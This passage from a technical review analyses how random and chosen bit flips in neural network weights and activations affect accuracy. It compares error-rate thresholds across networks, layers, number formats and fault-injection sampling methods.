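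On every curve, accuracy stays flat up to a threshold BER, declines slowly above it and then collapses. The collapse begins at a BER orders of magnitude above the threshold, so a designer who accepts a small loss of accuracy can tolerate a much higher BER. In the common format, the threshold ranges from 4 × 10⁻⁹ for VGG16 to 6 × 10⁻⁶ for LeNetCNN, a factor of 1,500.

Every network that had a tighter format tolerated flips better with it, and LeNetFC improved the most, by a factor of 10. Halving the range divides the expected squared error by four, so the theory predicts a fourfold improvement. Average error may understate the benefit, because a narrower range removes the largest errors, which are the most likely to change a label.

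### Counting flips instead of rates

The number of flips at a given BER depends on the network's size. VGG16 has 135 million 16-bit weights, or 2.16 billion bits, so its threshold BER of 4 × 10⁻⁹ corresponds to about 9 flips. LeNetCNN has 9.6 million bits, so its threshold of 6 × 10⁻⁶ corresponds to about 58. LeNetCNN's threshold is 1,500 times VGG16's when measured as a BER, but less than 7 times when measured in flips.

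Size therefore explains most of the gap in error rate. VGG16 has 225 times as many bits as LeNetCNN, so it receives 225 times as many flips at any given BER. But size does not explain why VGG16 begins to lose accuracy after 9 flips and LeNetCNN only after 58. One flip in 16 hits an MSB, so at its threshold VGG16 has on average about half an MSB flip and LeNetCNN has between three and four. VGG16 begins to lose accuracy at about the BER where the first MSB flip becomes likely.

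The remaining factor of 7 has several possible causes, and the results in Ares cannot separate them. VGG16 has 100 times as many classes and four times as many layers as LeNetCNN. It also starts with an error of 35%, compared with 0.9%, so it probably classifies many more images by a narrow margin. The comparison may make VGG16 look more tolerant of flips than it is, because about eight of its nine flips hit fully connected layers, which hold 89% of its weights. A wrong weight in those layers disturbs a single output instead of a whole channel.

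An older experiment on floating-point networks also suggests that the number of dangerous bits grows with the size of the network. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) flipped one bit at a time and counted the weights in which at least one flip did serious harm. Their share stayed near 50% as the network grew wider. Dropout and batch normalization, which might have made the network more robust, lowered the share by at most 6.3%. If the share is constant, doubling the number of weights doubles the number of dangerous bits and halves the BER at which the first serious fault is expected. The 50% figure does not apply to INT8, because the danger in floating point comes mainly from the exponent, which INT8 lacks.

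### Number of classes, spare accuracy and depth

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, give closer comparisons for INT8 networks. They describe a scheme that hides error-correcting bits in the low bits of a network's weights, and they also test networks without it. At a BER of 1%, the accuracy of an unprotected ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.1% to 87.5%. The same architecture trained on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 0.2%, close to chance.

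The two versions have the same depth and almost the same number of weights, so neither depth nor size can explain the difference. The number of classes can explain part of it, since Huang and colleagues found that one network lost accuracy sooner when it had to distinguish more classes. Spare accuracy, meaning the margin by which a network classifies its images correctly, probably explains part of it too, since the CIFAR-10 version's accuracy starts 19 points higher. The two causes are hard to separate because a task with more classes usually also leaves narrower margins.

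Rahaman and colleagues flipped bits only in the layers their scheme protects, which it picks because they are the most sensitive. In this test those layers hold about 10% of the weights, so the accuracies do not describe a network with 1% of all its bits wrong. The comparison between the two versions is still valid.

The same restriction makes their threshold for an unprotected ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a BER of 2 × 10⁻⁷, harder to interpret. That rate corresponds to about 41 flips if flips can reach all 204 million weight bits, but about 8 if they reach only the fifth of the weights that the scheme protected in the same series of tests. Either way, the BER is 50 times the threshold that Ares gave for VGG16.

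Depth by itself does not seem to be a disadvantage. With identical error correction and 3% of the exposed bits wrong, ResNet-50 lost 1.0 points of accuracy on ImageNet and ResNet-18 lost 2.7. ResNet-50 has more than twice as many weights and nearly three times as many layers, but it also starts with higher accuracy. This result fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that depth does not amplify a single fault.

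### Vision transformers and the role of format

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through layers that combine information from all the patches. Between these layers, fully connected layers apply the same weights to every patch. Most of this computation doesn't use convolutions, but a wrong weight in a fully connected layer still affects the whole image, as it does in a convolutional layer.

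*Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* (2025) applied the standard experiment to seven such networks with INT8 weights. It tested BERs from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² on ImageNet, with ten patterns of flips at each rate, and recorded the BERs at which each network's accuracy had fallen by 0, 1, 5 and 10 points. These thresholds varied by several orders of magnitude between networks, and larger networks with smaller patches generally tolerated higher rates.

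The large transformers held their accuracy longer than the base versions, the reverse of the pattern in Ares, where the largest network failed first. The large transformers have about 300 million weights and the base versions about 86 million, so at equal BER the large ones receive about 3.5 times as many flips.

The effect of patch size also shows that the number of flips does not alone determine how much accuracy a network loses. Changing the patches from 32 × 32 pixels to 16 × 16 barely changes the number of weights, so both versions receive about the same number of flips at any BER. Smaller patches divide the image into four times as many pieces and usually give the network a higher starting accuracy, so spare accuracy is a plausible explanation for the effect. The comparison is imperfect because, judging by the model names, one of the large networks was trained with a different recipe.

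Number format offers a way to reconcile the two studies. In the theory, the relative squared error of a neuron's output at a BER of p is about pR²/(3σ²), where R is the width of the quantization range and σ the typical size of a weight. Layers with many inputs tend to have smaller weights, since their sums would otherwise grow too large. A common rule for setting the weights before training makes σ² equal to 2/n for a layer with n inputs per neuron. Suppose trained weights still roughly follow it:

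| Inputs per neuron | Typical weight σ | Range of the 16-bit format in Ares | Range of a fitted INT8 format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | 28σ | 7.9σ |
| 4,608 | 0.02 | 384σ | 7.9σ |

At the same BER, the relative squared error is 184 times as large in the bigger layer when the range is fixed, but equal in both layers when the range is fitted to the weights. A format with one fixed range for all networks therefore puts large networks at a disadvantage, and INT8 with a separate scale for each layer or channel removes most of that disadvantage. A larger network can then benefit from its wider margins. Neither study varied size and format together, so this explanation is an inference from the formula.

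Being a transformer does not by itself predict how well a network tolerates flips. Rahaman and colleagues tested several modern networks on ImageNet with their strongest error correction, which repaired only the upper bits of the protected weights. The table gives the accuracy each network lost as the BER rose from 1% to 12%.

| Network | Type | Accuracy at 1% BER | Points lost by 12% BER |
|---|---|---|---|
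| Wide ResNet-50-2 | Convolutional | 83.91% | 0.3 |
| MaxViT-T | Convolutions and attention | 88.14% | 0.6 |
| RegNet-Y-16GF | Convolutional | 85.66% | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 82.72% | 1.8 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 86.50% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 85.50% | 7.6 |

The two pure transformers lost the most, even though the scheme repaired five bits in each of ViT-B/16's protected weights instead of the usual four. However, these figures partly reflect how well the error correction works on each network. A 12% BER is also far above any rate at which an unprotected ImageNet network works.

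### Do compact networks fail earlier?

MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 are compact networks designed for phones. They save weights by splitting an ordinary convolution into two steps. A depthwise convolution first applies a separate filter to each channel, and a 1 × 1 convolution then mixes the channels. A 3 × 3 depthwise filter has only 9 weights, while an ordinary 3 × 3 filter that reads 512 channels has 4,608.

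With so few weights, one flip can dominate the result. In an INT8 format with a range of 7.9σ, an MSB flip changes a weight by about 4σ. If the inputs are all of similar size, the correct output of a 9-weight filter typically varies by 3σ times the input, so the error is 1.3 times that variation. For the 4,608-weight filter, the error is only 6% of the output's typical variation. *ZeBRA* (2021), a study of chosen flips, describes how the damaged channel then takes on very large values, which the 1 × 1 convolution spreads to all of its output channels. In that study, a single chosen flip reduced an 8-bit MobileNetV2 to random guessing.

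Random flips seldom land in these filters, though, because the 17 depthwise layers of MobileNetV2 hold only about 64,000 of its 3.5 million weights, or less than 2%. MSB flips in depthwise filters reach an average of one per network only at a BER of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Below that rate, their weakness shows up as rare, severe failures more than as a drop in average accuracy.

The best available comparison under random flips again comes from networks protected by error correction. Rahaman and colleagues applied the same light error correction to four ImageNet networks. It covered the upper four bits of each weight in layers that hold 10% of the weights.

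| Network | Depthwise convolutions | Accuracy without faults | Points lost at 1% BER | Points lost at 3% BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 82.8% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-18 | No | 76.1% | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Yes | 83.4% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | Yes | 78.4% | 1.2 | 5.8 |

The two compact networks lost the most accuracy at both rates, even though they received fewer flips. MobileNetV2 has about a seventh as many weights as ResNet-50. Low starting accuracy cannot explain their lower tolerance either, since both start with higher accuracy than ResNet-18.

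The code corrects some flips before they affect the network, so the effective error rate in this test is lower than the nominal 1% or 3% BER. At 1%, the code should repair almost every error in the upper four bits, so the loss comes mainly from the lower four. At 3%, about one block in six contains more errors than the code can correct, and some flips in the upper bits survive. At 6%, the gap between the two networks widened further, with MobileNetV2 losing 14 points and ResNet-50 losing 3. The results at 1% and 3% are safer evidence, because at 6% more than two-thirds of the blocks should exceed the code's limit, which makes ResNet-50's near-complete recovery hard to explain.

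For comparison, Rahaman and colleagues quote results for five earlier error-correction schemes, which show the same pattern under bursts of bit flips. Under all five schemes, raising the BER from 1.5% to 3% reduced accuracy more for MobileNetV2 than for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and more for EfficientNet-B0 than for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Under one of them, E3-CODE, raising the BER from 1.5% to 6% reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.9% to 70.0% and MobileNetV2's from 69.9% to 36.9%.

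One result goes against the trend. With the strongest version of Rahaman and colleagues' own scheme and bursts at 6%, MobileNetV2 lost 0.6 points on ImageNet, compared with 2.3 for ResNet-50. This may be because the scheme repaired four bits per protected weight in MobileNetV2 and only three in ResNet-50, although EfficientNet-B0 also had four repaired bits and lost 7.2 points.

The evidence that compact networks fail earlier under random flips is therefore consistent but limited. A direct test would sweep the BER on unprotected INT8 versions of MobileNetV2 and ResNet, starting at about 10⁻⁸, and report the number of flips as well as the rate. The lowest rate in Rahaman and colleagues' unprotected comparison was 1%, and all four ImageNet networks were already close to chance accuracy at that rate.

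Studies of pruning, which removes weights from a network, have given results that seem to conflict. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) summarizes an earlier simulation in which an 8-bit network similar to AlexNet became more sensitive to flips as more of its weights were removed. In the floating-point tests by Bacellar and colleagues, heavily pruned networks did better than dense ones. The two findings are compatible if sensitivity means damage per flip, because pruning makes each remaining weight matter more but leaves fewer bits that can flip. A network that keeps a tenth of its weights receives about a tenth as many flips at equal BER, so it does better than the dense network unless each flip does more than ten times the damage.

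### Why an average can hide the worst cases

Most random bit flips in an INT8 network barely affect its accuracy. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) found that a single flip in a quantized network caused no observable loss of accuracy 99% of the time. Flipping 100 random weight bits in an 8-bit ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR-10, lowered accuracy by less than 1%. On ImageNet, *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) found that 100 random flips lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 by about 0.6%.

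The same 100 flips correspond to very different BERs in these two networks. The BER is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ in ResNet-20, which has about 0.27 million weights, and about 10⁻⁶ in ResNet-18, which has 93.5 million weight bits. The smaller network therefore tolerated a BER more than 40 times as high for a similar accuracy loss. As in Ares, much of the difference in tolerable BER between small and large networks disappears when they are compared by number of flips.

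A few chosen flips have a completely different effect. Rakin and colleagues reduced the same ResNet-18 from 69.5% accuracy to chance with 13 flips. Yao and colleagues ruined 12 different networks with between 2 and 24 flips each. More weights gave no protection against such flips:

| 8-bit network on ImageNet | Weight bits | Chosen flips needed to reach chance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 13 |
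| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 11 |
| AlexNet | 489 million | 17 |

The probability that 100 random flips in ResNet-18 would include one particular set of 13 bits is about 10⁻⁷⁸. Yao and colleagues found that a network has many sets of bits that ruin its accuracy when flipped, so the chance of hitting any one of them is higher, but random tests show that it is still very small. The exact combination also matters, because the network lost less accuracy when Yao and colleagues flipped additional bits alongside the chosen ones.

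Random patterns can still differ greatly in how much damage they do. Reagen and colleagues tested LeNetCNN with 100 patterns at a BER of 10⁻³ and found a mean classification error of 12.2% but a median of only 6.8%, because a minority of patterns did much more damage than the rest. The average error rose most in patterns where the network got about half of the classes consistently wrong and the other half right. A device with such a pattern would fail on the same kinds of object every time until it reloaded its weights.

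The rarest failures may not appear in an experiment. Suppose a compact network has 100 bits, any one of which would reduce it to guessing if flipped. At a BER of 10⁻⁶, a device has about one chance in 10,000 that at least one of these bits is flipped. The average accuracy across all devices would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points, and an experiment with 100 fault patterns would have a 99% chance of missing the failure. Among a million devices with independent faults at that rate, about 100 would fail this way.

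## Simulated flips one layer at a time: which layers fail first

Flipping bits across a whole network measures only its overall tolerance. To find the weakest layers, researchers flip bits in one layer at a time and leave the others intact. The resulting ranking of layers depends heavily on how many bits they flip in each one.

### Equal rates and equal counts

Two fair methods of comparing layers can rank them in opposite orders. One gives every layer the same BER, so layers with more bits receive more flips, as in a chip whose memory cells are all equally likely to fail. The other flips the same number of bits in every layer, which measures the harm done by each flip.

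Take a first convolution with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, which has 1,728 weights, and a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has 16.8 million. Suppose that a flip in the convolution does 1,000 times as much damage on average:

| | First convolution | Fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 weight bits | 13,824 | 134 million |
| Average accuracy loss per flip | 0.5 points | 0.0005 points |
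| Expected flips at a BER of 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 | 13.4 |
| Expected loss at that BER | 0.0007 points | 0.0067 points |

The convolution looks far more fragile than the fully connected layer when each receives one flip. At the same bit error rate, however, flips in the fully connected layer reduce accuracy about ten times as much, because that layer has 9,700 times as many bits.

The same reversal occurs in a real INT8 network. *Edge AI Trustworthiness* (2025) describes 825 million runs of a LeNet that reads handwritten digits with 98.05% accuracy. Each run had one flipped bit, and the runs covered all 10,000 images in the standard test set. The table uses only weight flips that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. For each layer, dividing the number of these flips by the number of flips injected gives the harm per flip. Multiplying that by the layer's size gives its share of the harm when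 every bit is equally likely to flip.

| Layer | Weight bits | Harm per flip (F5 = 1) | Share of harm at equal BER |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, convolution | 1,200 | 144 | 16% |
| C3, convolution | 19,200 | 17 | 30% |
| F5, fully connected | 384,000 | 1 | 35% |
| F6, fully connected | 80,640 | 1.4 | 10% |
| F7, fully connected, output | 6,720 | 15 | 9% |

A single flip is less likely to cause a wrong answer in F5 than in any other layer, but F5 causes the most wrong answers when all layers have the same bit error rate (BER). The shares are based on the assumption that the BER is low enough that two flips rarely occur together.

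Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested stuck-at faults in a larger LeNet-like network with 32-bit floating-point weights. With roughly equal numbers of faults per layer, a fault in a convolution was about 50% more likely to be harmful than one in a fully connected layer. But the convolutions hold only 1.6% of the weights, so if every bit were equally likely to fail, they would account for about 2% of the harmful faults.

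### Layer thresholds in Ares

Reagen and colleagues ran the equal-rate experiment on all six networks in Ares. In the deepest networks, they injected flips into blocks of similar neighbouring layers. For each layer or block, they recorded the highest BER that caused no accuracy loss and the BERs at which the classification error rose by 1%, 5% and 10%.

In CF-VGG, the CIFAR-10 network, the no-loss thresholds of the fourth convolutional block and the first fully connected layer differ by a factor of 2,781. The largest difference across networks is five orders of magnitude, between that fully connected layer and the fourth block of VGG16. The fully connected layer must be the more tolerant one in both comparisons. If it were the more fragile one, VGG16's fourth block would have to withstand tens of thousands of flips without losing accuracy, although VGG16 as a whole begins to lose accuracy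 after about nine.

Layer size explains part of the gap within CF-VGG. The network has 7.6 million convolutional weights and 270,000 fully connected ones. These totals match a common VGG layout, in which the fourth block has 5.9 million weights and the first fully connected layer has about 260,000. If CF-VGG uses that layout, the block would receive 22 times as many flips as the fully connected layer at equal BER, which leaves a factor of about 120 unexplained.

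CF-VGG's fourth block tolerates a BER roughly 36 times as high as VGG16's fourth block does. Size can't explain the gap, because the two blocks have the same number of weights in the usual layouts. The number of classes and VGG16's lower starting accuracy may explain part of it, as they may for the whole networks. VGG16 also processes larger images, so each weight in its fourth block contributes to more outputs.

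Very small layers can have high thresholds because they rarely contain a flip. The last layer of LeNetFC has only a thousand weights, so at a BER of 10⁻⁵ it usually contains no flips. Its error rises in steps as the expected number of flips grows.

Reagen and colleagues measured how quickly accuracy falls beyond the threshold. They used the length of the tail, which is the distance between the BER that first causes a loss and the BER that raises the error by 10%. The blocks of VGG16 had the longest tails and those of ResNet50 the shortest. A designer who accepts a small loss can therefore raise the BER much further in VGG16 than in ResNet50, where a small increase beyond the threshold causes a serious loss. Across the six networks, accuracy fell more gradually when the flips were in fully connected layers than when they were in convolutions.

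### What makes a layer fragile

*RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) provides a second set of equal-rate results, for five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit fixed-point numbers. Each value in a layer had a 1% chance of having one of its bits flipped. When the bit is chosen at random, this corresponds to a BER of about 6 × 10⁻⁴, far higher than the thresholds for whole ImageNet networks in Ares. The study ran 50 trials per layer on 512 images. The losses below are averages over seven kinds of fault and over faults in both weights and activations.

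| Network | Layers with the largest average loss, in points |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | Second convolution (57.9), first convolution (36.4) |
| SqueezeNet | First convolution (31.5), two parts of the next module (24.1 and 19.0) |
| ResNet18 | First convolution (39.3), convolutions in the first two residual blocks (15.9 and 12.7) |
| VGG16 | Final fully connected layer (18.3), second convolution (15.1) |
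| MobileNetV2 | 1 × 1 convolutions in blocks 2, 7 and 14 (20.4, 18.4 and 17.6) |

At this high rate, large layers are not the most fragile. AlexNet's first convolution loses more accuracy than its first fully connected layer, even though a 1% rate corrupts only about 230 of the convolution's roughly 23,000 weights, compared with about 380,000 of the fully connected layer's 38 million. This may be partly because the scores include activation faults, and the convolution produces far more activations.

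A layer's size should also matter less at high flip rates, where even small layers contain many flips and, in theory, a neuron's relative error does not depend on its number of inputs. This probably explains why the most fragile parts in Ares were large, deep blocks, while those found by Debnath and colleagues were mostly small early layers.

Weight reuse better explains the differences between convolutions. In the INT8 LeNet, C1 uses each weight at 784 positions, 7.8 times as many as the 100 in C3, and a flip in C1 does 8.4 times as much harm as one in C3. Reuse cannot explain the differences between the fully connected layers. F5, F6 and F7 all use each weight once per image, but a flip in F7 does 15 times as much harm as one in F5.

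F7 differs from F5 mainly in its distance from the output. A wrong weight in F7 directly changes one of the ten class scores, while a wrong weight in F5 changes one of 120 values, which later layers combine with many correct ones. Errors in VGG16's final layer also go straight into the class scores, and a single score that becomes too large is enough to change the label. These errors reduce accuracy more than errors in the second convolution do, even though the final layer performs only about 4 million multiply-accumulates per image, compared with 1.85 billion in the second convolution.

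Huang and colleagues found that errors keep much of their relative strength as they pass through a network, so being far from the output does not make early layers safe.

Residual connections may explain why ResNet18's first convolution is so fragile. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the effect of a fault inside the block is mixed with a correct copy of the input. The first convolution comes before all the blocks, so no correct copy bypasses it. It has about as many multiplications (118 million) as a convolution in the first residual block (116 million), so faults corrupt about as many in each at equal BER. Yet faults in the first convolution reduce the network's accuracy 2.5 times as much. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because AlexNet has no residual connections and its early layers are also fragile. ResNet50's short tails also show that residual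 connections don't guarantee a gradual decline.

The quantization range also affects the ranking, because the fixed range in Ares makes layers with many inputs per neuron more vulnerable. In CF-VGG, neurons in the fourth block have nine times as many inputs as those in the first fully connected layer, so their weights are probably about a third as large. With the fixed range, an MSB flip then causes about the same error relative to normal output in both places. With a separate INT8 scale for each layer, the relative error would be only a third as large in the block as in the fully connected layer. The 2,781-fold spread should therefore be smaller in an INT8 version, although nobody has repeated the experiment that way.

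Pooling probably matters little for weight faults. Max pooling can discard a single wrong activation, but a wrong weight disturbs a whole channel, so the largest value in each patch is usually wrong. AlexNet has pooling after its first, second and fifth convolutions, and of these only the first two are among its most fragile layers. None of these studies compared the same network with and without pooling, so the evidence is indirect.

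### Do early layers fail first?

Many papers state that faults in early layers do more damage than faults in later ones. *A Survey on Impact of Transient Faults on BNN Inference Accelerators* (2020), for example, draws this conclusion from injecting faults into networks with binary weights on a reconfigurable chip.

In tests on very small INT8 networks, the first layers had the highest failure rate per flip, and deeper layers usually needed more flips before an output changed. In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) ran three networks with 840 to 3,744 weights on a microcontroller, classifying satellite images into six types of land cover. They flipped one random bit in a layer, ran the whole dataset and compared every output with the fault-free result. If no output had changed, they flipped another bit and kept the earlier flips in place. Once an output differed, they reloaded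 the correct weights and started again, until they had collected 100 failures for each layer.

*SPINE* also includes 4-bit versions of the networks, stored with either two weights per byte (packed) or one (unpacked). The packed networks failed after fewer flips because about half of the flips in the unpacked networks hit unused bits. This comparison again uses equal numbers of flips. At equal BER, the four useful bits of each weight flip equally often in both layouts, so packing should not cause more wrong answers.

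In *SPINE*, low-order bits caused most of the wrong answers and sign bits in the 8-bit networks caused few, which seems to contradict the theory. Guimarães and colleagues explain that sign-bit flips tended to crash the program instead, and a crash does not count as a silent wrong answer. The result therefore does not show that sign-bit flips are harmless. Such crashes are unusual, because a wrong weight normally changes only the numbers, not whether the program finishes.

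The claim does not hold for the INT8 LeNet, where harm per flip is highest in the first layer, lowest in the middle and higher again at the output. Studies that test only a few layers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same kind of network. Ruospo and colleagues found another exception in a small version of YOLO, a network that locates objects in photographs. Only its first convolution was clearly more vulnerable than the rest, and the other convolutions were no more vulnerable than the fully connected layers. They used only seven images, and one crowded scene of horses produced far more errors than the others.

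For convolutional classifiers, a flip in the first layers is usually among the most harmful. But at a low, uniform BER, the first layer may have almost no flips, and large middle layers can cause more wrong answers in total. Even when all layers have the same high fault rate, the most fragile layers may be at the end of the network or spread across its middle, as in VGG16 and MobileNetV2.

### Estimating a layer's failure rate from a sample

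Trying every bit on every image quickly becomes impossible. Ruospo and colleagues instead inject a random sample of faults into each layer and calculate the sample size n from

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² × p(1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, t is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is the expected share of harmful faults. Researchers rarely know p in advance, so they set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. With a margin of 1%, a layer with 153,600 possible faults needs 9,039 injections, and one with 205 million needs 9,604. That is also the limit for larger layers (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01²), and it rises to about 16,600 at 99% confidence.

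Because of this limit, pooling the samples from all layers underweights the large ones. In the INT8 LeNet, F5 has 320 times as many weight bits as C1 but received only 14 times as many injections per image. The number of harmful flips in each layer therefore has to be scaled up to the layer's real size, as in the table above, to represent a chip with a uniform BER.

A margin of error of one percentage point is also too wide when harmful flips are rare. For a single image, about 0.3% of the weight flips in C1 and 0.002% of those in F5 turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A sample of 9,604 flips would therefore contain about 29 harmful ones in C1 and probably none in F5. Finding none would show only that the true share is probably below 0.03%. *Edge AI Trustworthiness* could measure the F5 rate because it repeated the injections for each of 10,000 images.

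Sampling estimates failure rates well when the rates are large enough to measure. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) checked it against an exhaustive campaign of 9.4 million activation faults in ResNet8, a small CIFAR-10 network with 32-bit floating-point numbers. They compared the estimated and true failure rates for each layer and bit position, and the average errors were all below the 1% target for two earlier sampling methods and their own.

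The method groups values that a flip would change by similar amounts, samples each group separately, and weights the results by how common the group is. This grouping cut the number of injections needed for activations from 740,354 with an earlier method to 34,934, and for the weights of the same network from 753,050 to 79,426. The savings would probably be smaller in INT8, where flipping a given bit always changes the stored integer by the same amount.

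*ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) instead favours the faults likely to do the most harm. It chooses which bits to test first using gradients, which measure how strongly each value affects the output. In floating-point networks, its samples contained up to 15 times as many critical faults as uniform random samples. Targeted sampling finds weak points quickly, but it overstates the average failure rate unless the researcher corrects for this selection.

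### Ranking bits by curvature

Sampling estimates how many bits in a layer are sensitive, but it does not identify them all. *FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024) ranks every weight bit without flipping it, using the curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. A small change in a weight raises the error far more if the loss curves steeply around the weight's current value than if it is flat there.

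The Hessian is the table of second derivatives that describes this curvature. For a network with n weights it has n² entries, too many to compute for most networks. FKeras therefore calculates only the k directions in which the loss curves most, and combines them into one score per weight:

score = λ₁(v₁ · θ)v₁ + … + λₖ(vₖ · θ)vₖ

Here θ is the list of all the weights, each v is one of the k directions, and each λ is the curvature along that direction. FKeras then ranks the MSBs of all the weights by this score, followed by all the second-highest bits, and so on down to the lowest.

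Weng and colleagues compared the ranking with exhaustive tests in which they flipped each weight bit, one at a time, in four small networks. One network classifies CIFAR-10 images, and the other three are autoencoders that compress sensor data from a particle detector. For the classifier, they called a bit sensitive if flipping it made the network misclassify at least one of the 8,313 test images it normally gets right.

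The table gives rank correlations for the MSBs, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. For comparison, it includes a simple ranking of the weights in the order they are stored, from the first layer to the last.

| Network | Weight bits | Sensitive bits | Front-to-back order | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 459,520 | 82.7% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Large autoencoder | 61,344 | 6.5% | 0.35 | 0.69 |
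| Medium autoencoder | 12,720 | 63.5% | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Small autoencoder | 10,240 | 100% | −0.20 | 0.75 |

Curvature ranks the most significant bits fairly well in all four networks. In the image classifier, however, it is barely better than ranking layers from front to back, and for the lowest bits it is worse (0.62 against 0.80). This is further evidence that flips in early convolutions do more harm. In the small autoencoder, which has only fully connected layers, there is a weak tendency for flips in later layers to do more harm.

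The ranking has two weaknesses. It uses curvature, which describes small changes around a weight's current value, but an MSB flip moves the weight by half its range. It also places every MSB ahead of every second-highest bit, although flipping some second-highest bits did more harm than flipping some MSBs. Across all bits, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.68.

The high share of sensitive bits in the classifier is consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that 99% of single flips cause no observable loss of accuracy. Changing one label among 8,313 images lowers accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points, which would be too small to notice in most experiments.

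Weng and colleagues also tested whether statistical sampling could find the sensitive bits. One version missed 76% of them in the CIFAR-10 classifier. Sampling leaves most bits untested by design, so it is a poor way to list the bits that need protection, though it may still be useful for estimating failure rates. Another method, BinFI, searches each weight for the lowest bit that matters and assumes that all higher bits matter too. That assumption usually holds, but not for every weight, and BinFI missed 676 of the 8,080 sensitive bits in the medium autoencoder.

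### Which flips are critical?

Some engineers instead try to predict harmful flips with a simple rule. Two common rules are that flips from 0 to 1 are worse than flips from 1 to 0, and that a flip is worse if it moves a number away from zero. *Edge AI Trustworthiness* tests both on the INT8 LeNet, counting a flip as critical if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

| Location of the flip | Critical flips from 0 to 1 | Critical flips that moved the integer away from zero |
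|---|---|---|
| Weights | 48% | 81% |
| Biases | 12% | 99.9% |
| Activations | 44% | 17% |
| Input pixels | 93% | 96% |

The direction of a flip doesn't reliably predict how much harm it does, because in two's complement a change from 0 to 1 raises the number at seven bit positions and lowers it at the eighth. For weights, flips from 1 to 0 were more harmful in the convolutions, while flips from 0 to 1 were more harmful in the last two layers.

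The distance rule works for weights, biases and pixels but seems to fail for activations, probably because of the zero point. This software's version of ReLU has a minimum output of −128 instead of 0, which is what INT8 software produces when the integer −128 represents a real value of zero. Outside the last layer, the eight most common critical changes to activations all started from −128 and ended at another negative number or at 0. Each moved the integer closer to 0 but the real value further from zero, so these flips follow the distance rule when distance is measured from the zero point.

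Some flips correct a wrong answer. In the INT8 LeNet, 99.85% of flips had no effect on the label, and for every ten flips that introduced a mistake, about four others corrected one. Average accuracy therefore fell by only 0.06 points, from 98.05% to 97.99%. Among the weight flips that changed whether an answer was right, corrections made up 41% in layer C3 but only 14% in F7, which is nearer the output.

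## Simulated faults in activations and arithmetic circuits

Most of the experiments so far flipped bits in stored weights. A bit flip in an activation affects only one image, but a faulty multiplier can corrupt every product it computes.

### Activations compared with weights

Reagen and colleagues repeated their whole-network test in Ares with flips only in the activations. The highest bit error rate (BER) without accuracy loss was 2 × 10⁻⁷ or lower in the two ImageNet networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and 10⁻⁵ or higher in LeNetFC, LeNetCNN and TiGRU. In most of the six networks, activations tolerated flips about as well as weights or better. In VGG16 and ResNet50, they tolerated up to 50 times the BER that weights did.

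Reagen and colleagues suggest weight reuse in convolutions as the reason, but they offer this as intuition and did not test it.

Reuse cannot be the whole explanation, because equal BERs in a convolutional layer's weights and activations corrupt equally many multiplications. In ResNet50, the average activation is even used more often than the average weight, at 390 times (3.9 billion multiply-accumulates divided by 10 million activations) compared with 156 (3.9 billion divided by 25 million weights).

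The number of bits explains more of the gap between activations and weights. VGG16 has 15 million activations of 17 bits each, or 255 million bits, compared with 2.16 billion weight bits. The factor of 50 appears to come from this network, whose weights have a threshold of 4 × 10⁻⁹ flips per bit, which would put the activation threshold at 2 × 10⁻⁷. At these thresholds, about 51 activation bits or 9 weight bits flip, so the gap is only about sixfold when measured in flips.

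The small networks also have high thresholds partly because they have few activations. LeNetFC has 410 activations of 8 bits each, so at a BER of 10⁻⁵, bits flip during inference on only about one image in 30.

Number format may explain much of the remaining sixfold gap. The weight threshold comes from the common 16-bit format, whose range is hundreds of times the size of a typical weight in a large layer. Reagen and colleagues chose a separate activation format for each network. Activation errors also partly cancel, and max pooling can discard some of them.

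### INT8 activations and late layers

In an INT8 network, activations can tolerate bit flips less well than weights. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* compares flips in weights, activations and input pixels on CIFAR-10, with a separate quantization range for each layer's weights. Input flips occurred once, before the first layer, and activation flips after every block of convolution, normalization and ReLU.

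| Location of the flips | Test error without flips | At a BER of 0.1% | At a BER of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5.0% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Activations | 5.2% | 7.4% | 21.6% |
| Input pixels | 5.0% | 10.8% | 22.8% |

This comparison favours the weights because training limited their size to make the network tolerate weight flips. But even without that limit, weight flips raised the error from 4.3% to 5.5% at a BER of 0.1% and to 11.3% at 0.5%, still a smaller increase than activation flips caused in the limited network. The experiment did not test activation flips in a network without the limit, which might tolerate them somewhat better, since a tighter limit made activation flips more harmful.

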